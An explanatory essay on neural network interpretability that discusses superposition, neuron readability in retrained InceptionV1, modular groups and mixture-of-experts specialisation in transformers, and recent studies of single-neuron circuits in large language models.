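A long enough chain of resemblances can connect almost any two categories. If every category resembles ten others, three steps could reach up to 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 categories, more than ImageNet has. Overlap between neighbours would lower that number, but a plausible chain from flowers to broccoli is still weak evidence by itself.

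The order of events is more informative. If the neuron grew this way, copies of the network saved during training should show it responding to yellow things before broccoli. The intermediate examples should usually still activate the finished neuron. One could also measure the chains between pairs of things, which should be shorter when both activate the same neuron than when they activate different neurons.

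Cammarata also applied the idea to the original architecture by retraining it and following the least readable neurons in its deep layers. These neurons were growing too far into "reasonable, adjacent territory". This finding is more relevant to the original network than clean neurons in the new one, however many there are.

### Less superposition or none

The new version's last layer is readable, so depth alone doesn't make neurons unreadable. If the new version has residual connections, they complicate this slightly because they let a signal skip blocks. Some of the last layer's input could then reach it after far fewer steps, even though the layer is just as deep.

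The conclusion that the old network had no superposition is harder to support. Without residual connections, each block has to pass on everything that later layers will need. If a block has 100 neurons and uses 60 to carry earlier results forward, only 40 are left for new features. With residual connections, the running sum carries the earlier results, so all 100 can compute something new. Two networks of the same size can therefore have very different amounts of room for features. "Model size" also normally means the total number of weights, so the last layer might have become wider even though the network as a whole did not grow.

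The new components could thus have removed a shortage of neurons that was causing superposition. Cammarata's description of the late layers as overflowing fits such a shortage quite well. But Cammarata thinks the network responded by spreading its neurons into neighbouring concepts, whereas under the superposition explanation they took on unrelated ones.

The new components might also have moved superposition out of the neurons, the only place the original InceptionV1 could have it, and into the running sum, where Linsefors expects it in language models. If a modern image network works the same way, its neurons could be perfectly readable while its running sum contained many overlapping features.

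*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Cammarata also doesn't claim to have settled how they work.

Training the old architecture across the same 300-fold range of sizes would help distinguish these explanations. If its last layer became readable once it had enough neurons, the original problem was probably too few neurons. If the layer stayed equally hard to read at every width, something else in the design was the cause. A third set of networks could add the new components one at a time. These experiments should also vary dropout, the other suspected cause in the last block.

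Gao reports Cammarata's view that better-performing models are easier to interpret, whether they are old convolutional networks, new ones or transformers. If the new components also made InceptionV1 more accurate, better training in general could account for some of the improvement in interpretability. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest retrained networks are still readable, though they are presumably much less accurate than the largest. Comparing checkpoints of the old and new networks with equal accuracy would be fairer.

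### Smaller networks with coarser neurons

The small networks are the most serious problem for the capacity argument, which predicts that more neurons will mix unrelated concepts when neurons are scarce. Cammarata found that neurons in small networks represent broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where larger networks have several for specific kinds.

The toy models of superposition give no advantage to this solution. Take the earlier network with five equally likely features and two hidden dimensions, and put two features on one neuron and three on the other. Whenever one of the three is present with a value of 1, the network can't tell which it is. Its best output is one third for each, which gives a squared error of (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3. For the other two features, the error is 1/2. The average is

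(2 × 1/2 + 3 × 2/3) / 5 = 0.6.

A network that leaves out three features has the same average error, while the pentagon's is only 0.19. So when features are rare, as they are here, the toy network should learn superposition rather than coarser neurons.

Unlike the features in the toy models, some real features are similar to each other. If the later layers only use whether a car is present, a neuron that combines all cars causes no error. In the toy models, confusing a sports car with a minivan would be as large an error as confusing it with a flower. Coarse neurons suggest that a network with too few neurons first loses the distinctions that matter little. The toy models can't show this because they have no similar features to confuse.

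The small networks may still contain these distinctions. A car neuron might have an activation of 1 for sports cars and 0.8 for minivans, with other neurons providing further small differences. Someone looking only at its strongest activations would still call it a clean car neuron. To test this, one could train a linear classifier to identify the kind of car from all the neurons in the layer. If it did much better than one could do using the individual neurons' labels, the layer would contain fine distinctions that no single neuron represents. The next step would be to check whether the network uses them.

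Cammarata's team also tried a much more severe restriction, cutting mixed3b from 480 neurons to ten and retraining the network from scratch. This block has no residual connection around it, so all the information had to pass through the ten neurons. Gao reports that all ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier detectors for different orientations, and two others covered various round shapes.

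The 48-fold reduction is impressive, but mixed3b is not the best layer for testing superposition. Curves occur in most photographs, and the toy models predict that features this common will be dropped rather than stored in superposition. The block also has outputs at 28 × 28 positions in the standard network, so it is less narrow than ten neurons suggest. Later layers can compute a curve's orientation from the positions where the general curve neuron is active. The same reduction in mixed5b would be a better test, because features there should be rarer and there are only 7 × 7 positions.

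Gao adds that sparse autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the neurons, and suggests that these features may be artefacts of the method. Broad features could instead come from a poor dictionary, such as one that merges features that often occur together. Autoencoders do sometimes reveal features that the neurons don't, such as curve detectors in the early layers of the original network for orientations that no single neuron covers.

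### The branches of the retrained network

Nobody appears to have checked whether branch specialisation returns along with readable neurons. Researchers needed autoencoders in the later blocks because they could not label the neurons there, but that obstacle would be gone if 99 per cent of neurons were readable. If the retrained network keeps InceptionV1's branches, someone could label every neuron without knowing which branch it is in, then count each family's neurons by branch, as Voss and colleagues did for curves. In the last block, if the branches keep their original sizes, a family distributed in proportion to branch size would have about 12.5 per cent of its neurons in the 5×5 branch.

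Even if neurons are readable, those in the same family may form in different branches. All branches of a block receive the same inputs, so a clean detector for dog ears could form in one branch and one for dog snouts in another. Residual connections might weaken the grouping further by also giving every branch the outputs of much earlier blocks.

If the retrained network resembles ConvNeXt more than InceptionV1, it has no such branches to count. One would have to treat its residual blocks as branches, as Voss and colleagues suggest, and test whether each block specialises.

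The old network's features would also be worth recounting with Cammarata's new labels. If neurons that looked like dog detectors respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, some of the "animal" features that Bozoukov found in the 5×5 branches may also respond to pose. Testing those branches on photographs of vehicles, furniture and tools, taken from the front and the side, would show whether they specialise in animals or in the direction an object faces.

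## Groups of neurons and experts in transformers, layer by layer

The neurons in a transformer's feedforward block, or MLP, aren't divided into branches, and their order doesn't matter. Swapping two neurons in the same MLP, along with their input and output weights, leaves the MLP's computation unchanged. Groups of neurons in an ordinary transformer therefore depend on the rule used to decide which neurons belong together, and different rules have led researchers to different conclusions about how modularity varies with depth. Mixtures of experts are an exception because their designers divide the neurons into experts before training. These experts are the part of today's language models most similar to InceptionV1's parallel branches.

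### Grouping neurons that have no neighbours

MoEfication, named after "mixture of experts", groups neurons by their input weights. Each neuron has one weight for each dimension of its input, and two neurons with similar weights are usually active on the same inputs. The method uses balanced k-means clustering, which starts with k centres, assigns every neuron to a nearby centre while keeping the groups equal in size, moves each centre to the average of its neurons' weights, and repeats the last two steps.

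Suppose an MLP has two inputs and four neurons, with input weights (1, 0), (0.9, 0.2), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.8). With k = 2, the method puts the first two neurons in one group and the last two in the other. If the first input is high for program code and the second for poetry, the method has found a code group and a poetry group without labels. Zhang and colleagues divided T5's MLPs into 16 such groups per layer. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) used 96 groups per layer in a vision transformer and 128 in the language model Mistral 7B.

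Researchers can also compare two sets of neurons directly, without clustering, such as the 100 most relevant to arithmetic and the 100 most relevant to grammar. If the sets share 20 neurons, the overlap is 20 per cent. The Jaccard index divides those 20 by the 180 distinct neurons in the two sets combined, which gives 11 per cent. For two random sets that each contain 1 per cent of a model's neurons, the overlap expected by chance is 1 per cent and the expected Jaccard index is about 0.5 per cent.

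### Do the groups have functions?

Zhang and colleagues scored neurons on 576 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 529 were about the sense of an ambiguous word, 39 were about whether a fact was correct, and eight came from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. For each question, they ranked the test sentences by a neuron's highest activation on any word and computed the average precision. For example, if the answer is yes for two of four sentences, and those two rank first and third, the precision is 1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third, so the score is their average, 0.83.

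They then took the best 1 per cent of neurons in a layer for each question and tested whether these clustered in particular experts. For word senses, random groups of neurons passed this test two-thirds to three-quarters as often as the experts did. The results for facts and tasks are much clearer:

| Model | Function | Experts that passed | Random groups that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | Word senses | 35% | 23% |
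| Switch Transformer | Facts | 26% | 5% |
| Switch Transformer | Tasks | 22% | 0.3% |
| T5 | Word senses | 34% | 25% |
| T5 | Facts | 21% | 6% |
| T5 | Tasks | 12% | 0.7% |

The Switch Transformer rows are stronger evidence than the T5 rows. MoEfication groups T5's neurons by the similarity of their input weights, so it would be odd if the neurons in a group had nothing in common. Switch Transformer's neurons were assigned to experts before training, when their weights were random, so the differences between experts came from training.

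To test whether T5 depends on its groups, Zhang and colleagues divided each layer into 96 smaller groups and added noise to those with the highest task scores in the last four layers. Disturbing 10 per cent of the groups in those layers, or about 3 per cent of those in the whole model, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30 per cent, to the level of random guessing. Disturbing an equal number of individually chosen neurons did less damage once the share disturbed passed 6 per cent. They conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate, but redundancy could produce the same result. Neurons with similar input weights can substitute for each other, so disturbing individually chosen neurons may leave enough of each group intact for it to keep working.

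Switch Transformer depended less on particular experts. With the router limited to task-specialised experts in the last four layers, the model averaged 74.5 on seven tasks after fine-tuning. It averaged 72.8 with only unspecialised experts and 73.2 with no restriction. The difference is small, but fine-tuning could have compensated for the restriction.

The groups form early. In new training runs, the ranking of experts by score was nearly stable after about 15 per cent of the training steps, while the ranking of single neurons took about 75 per cent. An average over many neurons is steadier than one neuron, but that can't fully explain the difference, because random groups of the same size settled more slowly than the real groups.

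Pochinkov and colleagues tested whether weight-based groups match subjects. For each of 20 classes of photograph, and for each kind of text, such as biology, code and emails, they selected the neurons whose typical activation on that material differed most from their activation on broader data. They counted the selected neurons in each group, sorted the groups from most to fewest, and measured the area under the cumulative curve. If four groups contain three selected neurons each, the area is 0.5. If they contain nine, one, one and one, it is 0.75. With many groups, it approaches 1 when a single group contains all the selected neurons.

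A random selection would score more than 0.5, because some groups get more neurons than others by chance. Mistral has 14,336 neurons per layer, and randomly selecting 3.4 per cent of them across 128 groups gives a score of about 0.64. A copy of the network with random weights is therefore a better baseline than 0.5, and Pochinkov and colleagues included one for each model. The trained networks matched their groups better than the random copies. In the vision transformer, the match was strongest in the early layers. In Mistral, it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle.

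Training doesn't fully explain the overlaps between subjects, because pairs of subjects that shared many neurons in a trained network tended to share many in its random copy too. Pochinkov and colleagues see this as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a network contains useful parts before training begins. A simpler explanation is that biology abstracts and medical papers have many words in common, so even random neurons respond to them in similar ways. Heap and colleagues found readable autoencoder features in random language models, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing such patterns to the network. Training did greatly increase the overlap between closely related classes that shared few neurons in the random network, such as the two vehicle classes.

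Removing neurons gave mixed results. When Pochinkov and colleagues removed Mistral's neurons for medical papers, the model also did worse on exam questions about anatomy and medical genetics. But removing its neurons for a collection of philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 per cent of its original level, and on the philosophy papers only to 78 per cent. Perhaps these neurons mostly processed languages other than English.

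### Where the best specialists are

For each question, Zhang and colleagues also recorded the score of the best neuron in every layer. For word senses and facts, this score changed little with depth. For tasks, it rose towards the last layers in both models. They suggest that the tasks are harder and so need more layers of processing. They did not fine-tune the models, so the rise was not a result of training on the tasks.

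*Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same score to two newer chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The requests were of seven kinds: coding, maths, grammar, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. Each kind made up a seventh of the data, so a neuron whose activity was unrelated to the kind of request would score about 0.14. For coding, maths and translation, the best neuron scored above 0.8 in most layers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to how different these requests look from ordinary English. A neuron can score highly by responding to digits, programming keywords or Chinese characters, which it can do in almost any layer.

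Such specialists were rare. The average neuron scored no better than chance, and the best neuron scored far higher than those at the edge of the top 5 per cent. Switching off the top 5 per cent for one kind of request usually hurt performance on that kind most. But switching off the knowledge neurons in Llama or the translation neurons in Mistral hurt performance on every kind. Xiao and colleagues suspect that these sets included neurons that are active on most inputs, which a score based on correlation doesn't rule out.

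The best neuron's score also doesn't show how a layer represents a feature. Gurnee and colleagues investigated this with sparse probes, simple classifiers limited to k neurons. One neuron is enough to identify a feature if a probe works well with k = 1, but the feature is spread over several neurons if the probe needs more. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

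In the early layers, they found many neurons that each responded to a large number of unrelated word sequences. Several of these neurons together represented the compound "social security", for example. If one neuron were active for "social security", "prime minister" and "blood pressure", and another for "social security", "hard drive" and "high school", only "social security" would activate both. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a layer could distinguish far more compounds than it has neurons, as long as few of them occur at once.

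Features such as "this is Python code" seemed to have dedicated neurons, mostly in the middle layers, although Gurnee and colleagues say they couldn't prove that any neuron had only one meaning. They also looked in each layer for the large weights and negative biases that accompany superposition in toy networks. By this measure, the first quarter of the MLP layers used substantially more superposition than the rest.

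The usual argument from depth is based on the assumption that features become rarer in deeper layers, which would lead to the opposite result. That assumption may hold for photographs, but some of the rarest features in text are available to the first layers, since any particular pair of words is much less common than French or Python. The result is also evidence against Linsefors's view that MLP neurons are mostly free of superposition, at least in early layers, though weights and biases are indirect evidence.

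### Forty-six tasks and four domains

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their activation alone. Their 46 tasks included eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these domains with a different network in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".

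A neuron's score for one pair is

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient is how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that neuron. If the activations are 2.0 and 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the score is 0.6. This approximates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt. Han and colleagues added up the scores over all pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons in each of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

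The average Jaccard index was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Because the sets are equal in size, this means two tasks share about 23 per cent of their neurons within a domain and 6 per cent across domains. Independent random sets would share 0.1 per cent. The four domains therefore use largely different neurons, but tasks from different domains still share nearly 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance.

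The separation is also limited to the most important neurons. With the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, tasks share about 25 per cent of these neurons within a domain and 19 per cent across domains, compared with 5 per cent by chance. Han and colleagues note that the larger sets are diluted by weaker and less specialised neurons, and that some convergence is mathematically unavoidable.

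A clustering algorithm that used only the overlaps largely reproduced the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. This index compares which pairs of items two groupings put together, and is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. It would be 0.76 if the algorithm had put four of the 20 formal tasks with the language tasks and made no other mistakes. But Han and colleagues told the algorithm to produce four clusters, so the result doesn't show that four is the natural number of clusters.

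They next took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a different task, replaced their activations with those from that task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. Altering language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 on tasks outside the domain, while altering neurons from other domains reduced accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points, which is the pattern of a double dissociation. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because the difference between the drops within the domain (7.9 points) and outside it (2.0) was not statistically significant.

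The size of these drops depends on what replaces the neurons' activations. An activation from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas an average activation only removes information. In the one model that Han and colleagues tested both ways, using averages reduced the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8 points and the drop outside it from 3.6 to 0.6 points. The drop was still larger within the domain, but the model performed quite well without those neurons.

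Tasks in the same domain might also share neurons because their prompts use similar words. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which captures the meanings of words for people and objects but fails the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated the language tasks from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This is a good control for the wording of the prompts, but it is less useful for the answers. The arithmetic tasks all end in numbers, so neurons that make numbers more likely would appear in all of them, and GPT-2 may not use such neurons in the same way if it can't work out the answer.

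The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but they were mostly different neurons for each domain. Only language also had a substantial number in the early layers. Han and colleagues infer that the early layers parse the text and the later layers reason about it.

Their method may exaggerate this contrast, because they scored neurons only at the last position of the prompt. In the subtraction example, that position contains an equals sign in both versions, so a neuron there can't react to the change from 132 to 130 until attention has carried information from the number's position. The method also misses neurons that process the number at its own position. In some of the language tasks, the changed word is the last one, as in "Grace noticed that" and "Grace noticed those", so even the first layer can respond to the difference directly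 unless an instruction follows the word. Scoring neurons at every position would show how much of the early language peak remains.

### What changes as models grow

Model size needs separate attention because the later layers of a large model differ from those of a small one in more than depth. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which recur in independently trained models. They ran two models on the same text or images and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the other's most strongly correlated counterpart.

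The number of Rosetta neurons grew with the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a tenfold increase in neurons gives about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls by about 60 per cent. This trend held for language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. Networks with random weights had few Rosetta neurons and no such trend.

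The claim that neurons become more selective with scale applies only to this shrinking minority. In the language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the vectors for all next tokens and measured whether a few tokens stood out. Rosetta neurons became more selective by this measure as models grew, while the other neurons' scores stayed close to zero. In vision models, they used another AI model to judge whether each neuron responded to one coherent thing, based on the images that activated it most. The share of neurons that passed rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest.

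Larger Pythia models also had more Rosetta neurons that responded most strongly to code and maths. Ranking a mixed collection of functions by the activation of one such neuron picked out the JavaScript functions almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98. Dravid and colleagues found no comparable shift towards code and maths in randomly chosen neurons that had no match.

They explain these trends with a model of how a network divides a limited capacity. Features have ranks r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with importance proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The network decides how cleanly to isolate each feature on a single neuron, s_r, so as to maximise

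Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN.

Here w_r is the feature's importance, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. The best solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 for the rest,

where the cutoff r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7, so a network needs roughly 3.2 times as many neurons to isolate twice as many features. The extra neurons also make the features above the cutoff in importance cleaner, which is why the matching neurons become more selective.

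The model fits well, but it assumes that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the fit isn't evidence that superposition makes the other neurons unselective. Neurons could also fail to match because two networks divide similar concepts differently. For example, one might have separate neurons for lorries and buses, while the other has a single neuron for large vehicles.

Rosetta neurons do not seem to concentrate at any particular depth. Dravid and colleagues divided Pythia and the vision model OpenCLIP into 12 bands from input to output. Some sizes, such as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, had many matches in the early layers, but no pattern held across all sizes.

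### Experts as branches

In a mixture of experts, the output of a layer is

y = Σ g_i E_i(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is the weight from the router, which is zero for experts that the router doesn't select. The experts usually have the same shape, so filter width, a complication in InceptionV1, can't explain why they specialise.

Routing is another strong reason experts become different. In Brokman and Gilboa's account of branches, an example changes a branch only if the branch's output is sensitive to it. An unselected expert has no sensitivity to the input. If one expert starts out slightly better at closing brackets, the router can learn to send it more of them. That expert then improves at closing brackets, while the other experts learn nothing from those inputs. Designers often limit this process by adding a load-balancing term that penalises uneven use of the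 experts.

Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts networks to have less superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by adding a router to their toy model. In one comparison, a dense network with 20 features and six hidden dimensions represented ten features, while a matching mixture of three experts with two dimensions each represented eight. Any two features in the dense network could interfere, but features in different experts could not, because the router used only one expert at a time.

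With 100 features, Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with mixtures of four, ten and 20 experts that had the same total number of dimensions. The number of features per dimension was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose. This decline may come partly from their formula, which divides by the number of active experts (one, two and five in the three mixtures). The division makes sense if only one active expert represents each feature and has larger weights to make up for the others. Otherwise, it causes part of the decline. The dense network also reconstructed its inputs better, so the mixtures gave up some accuracy in avoiding superposition.

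*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in real language models, using the sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues on 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX and programming code. Probes consistently identified concepts better from neurons inside experts than from neurons in dense models, and the advantage was greatest when the probe could use only one neuron. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, clearly beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Mixtral, whose router selects a quarter of the experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose router selects about 6 per cent.

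The comparison favours mixtures of experts, partly because Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer for each concept and, in a mixture, the best expert. A mixture with 128 experts in each of 48 layers has 6,144 candidates, while a dense model with the same number of layers has 48. Models with sparser routing often have more experts too, so the larger number of candidates could partly explain the trend with sparsity.

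They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. The examples were initially half positive and half negative, but the router may have changed that balance. A probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples are positive and 0.97 if 95 per cent are. Without rebalancing, some of the results attributed to clean neurons may be due to the router. A fairer test would give each dense model as many candidate groups of neurons as the model with experts has, and match the share of positive examples.

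Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow operations. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether experts handle broad subjects, such as biology, or particular tokens. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX fits neither description well, because it does only one job within one kind of text. A language model labelled the experts using passages where they had a strong effect, and another model tested the labels on new passages. An untrained router would be a useful control, because it would also tend to send similar tokens to the same expert, and some of the resulting groups of tokens might be easy to describe.

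The probes used the best layer for each concept, so they don't show how results change with depth. In Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, task scores rise towards the last layers. The same rise in T5, which has no router, suggests that the router isn't responsible for it.

### Why the depth profiles differ

| Study | Networks | Measure | Profile over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | T5, Switch Transformer | Score of the best neuron in each layer | Rises for tasks, nearly flat for word senses and facts |
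| Gurnee and colleagues | Seven Pythia models | Neurons needed per feature, and weights | Shared neurons in the first quarter, apparently dedicated ones in the middle |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Vision transformer | Concentration of a class's neurons in weight-based groups | Strongest early |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Mistral 7B | The same, for kinds of text | Stronger early and late than in the middle |
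| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Score of the best neuron in each layer | High in most layers for coding, maths and translation |
| Han and colleagues | Six models, 24 to 123 billion parameters | Position of the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer | Middle to late for all domains, also early for language |
| Dravid and colleagues | Pythia, OpenCLIP | Share of matching neurons at each depth | No consistent profile |

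Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that the middle layers are specialised, and Pochinkov and colleagues' results suggest that they are not, but both can be right. If a middle layer has one neuron for Python and another for French, a sparse probe finds them easily. The concentration score is high only when many neurons respond to the same subject and have similar input weights, so a few dedicated neurons hardly affect it. Pochinkov and colleagues also selected the same proportion of neurons in every layer for this test. In a layer with few real specialists, most of the selected neurons would be weak specialists, which are likely to scatter.

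Early layers can score well on concentration because their inputs are still close to the original words or image patches, so neurons that respond to the typical vocabulary of a subject probably have similar input weights. Mistral's second peak may arise because its last layers help predict the next word, which again depends on vocabulary. The vision transformer, which classifies whole images instead of predicting a next word, showed no second peak.

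The profiles based on the best neuron differ mainly because the tasks differ in difficulty. A neuron can recognise code from a few symbols, so good coding neurons appear in almost every layer. Some of the T5 tasks require deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and no neuron can do this until attention has combined information from both. The measure also ignores how many good neurons a layer has, so a layer with one excellent neuron scores as well as a layer with a hundred.

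Only the Pythia depth profile in the table is about superposition, and it shows superposition mostly near the input. So if these models' later layers do lose some kind of grouping, a growing shortage of neurons is not an obvious explanation. However, the largest Pythia model here has 6.9 billion parameters, and no study in the table repeated the comparison of weights and biases on the much larger models that Han and colleagues studied.

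## Single neurons in large language models

In 2023, two attempts to interpret individual neurons in language models failed almost completely, and many researchers turned to autoencoder features instead. Work published in 2026 reached nearly the opposite conclusion, at least for newer models and with better tools. If it holds, superposition inside neurons is a much weaker explanation for missing modules in these models.

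### The results that turned researchers away

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, which according to Cammarata means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer and found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

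In the other attempt, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance.

Both scores depend on the explainer as well as the neuron. A neuron that responds to something simple counts as uninterpretable if GPT-4 failed to notice the pattern. The one-layer model is also unusual, because its 512 neurons have to do all the feedforward processing.

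Superposition was the leading explanation for these results, but it couldn't be the only one. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) uses a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, to explain why training can favour polysemantic neurons. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each calls for a different next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore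 favours the polysemantic neuron, which means that a neuron being hard to interpret does not prove superposition.

### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Each example pairs two beginnings of a sentence, such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". In harder versions, other words come between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

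Like Han and colleagues, Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its change in activation by a gradient, but they computed the gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations. They used 300 pairs to choose the highest-scoring neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. In the test, they let these neurons (the circuit) work normally and fixed all the others at their average activations.

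Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit working − m with nothing working) / (m of the full model − m with nothing working).

Completeness uses the same formula, except that the circuit is fixed at its averages and the rest of the model runs normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 when everything is fixed at its average. If m is 3.6 with only the circuit running and 0.4 with only the rest of the model running, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.1.

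Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfect by both measures, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. A neuron that matters at two words counts twice, so a circuit may contain fewer distinct neurons than its count. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller, although each autoencoder had eight times as many features as its input had dimensions.

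Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they represented neurons by the output of the MLP, in which each number is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the layer, instead of by the neurons' own activations. Arora and colleagues found that using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Their method of computing gradients closed the rest of the gap between neurons and autoencoders.

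Some questions require a model to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. In one study of such questions, small sets of neurons represented the step from the city to the state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

These results show that researchers can trace a computation through neurons without first training an autoencoder, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responds to plural subjects might also respond to text about chemistry, and a test using only short sentences about parents and athletes would not reveal this.

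### Counting jobs by the sign of the activation

In the image networks, a neuron's activation is never negative. Neurons in models such as Llama and Qwen work differently. Each has two lists of input weights, g and u, and its activation for an input x is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x).

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. When g · x is large and positive, SiLU leaves it almost unchanged and the gate is open. When g · x is negative, the result is close to zero and the gate is nearly closed. The second factor, u · x, can have either sign. If g · x is 4 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −7.9. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a positive multiple of −w.

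Cammarata therefore counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for mixtures of experts and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

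These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent for GPT-2. Cammarata counts poles rather than whole neurons, so a neuron with positive activations for football and negative ones for cookery counts as two clean poles instead of one polysemantic neuron. Counting poles makes sense for these models, since a neuron's positive and negative activations add opposite vectors, but it raises the score. "One main job with related offshoots" is also a more lenient standard than requiring an explanation to capture half the variance.

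The result depends on how many weak activations one includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations also cover other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Some activations that seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

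Much of the remaining variety fits recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its job to similar cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This chain is more convincing than the one from flowers to broccoli because each step follows closely from the last. But anyone who accepts such chains will rarely count a neuron's jobs as unrelated.

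Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so even the small unexplained share of 2 to 4 per cent is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Cammarata warns against reading too much into the exact percentages and considers it more important to know why things share a neuron.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped its firings into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the great majority of their effect. One neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

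By this definition, a neuron can respond to very different texts and still have one mode if it does the same thing in all of them. This is a sensible way to study what the model computes, but having one mode is different from being monosemantic, which was originally defined by the inputs that activate a neuron.

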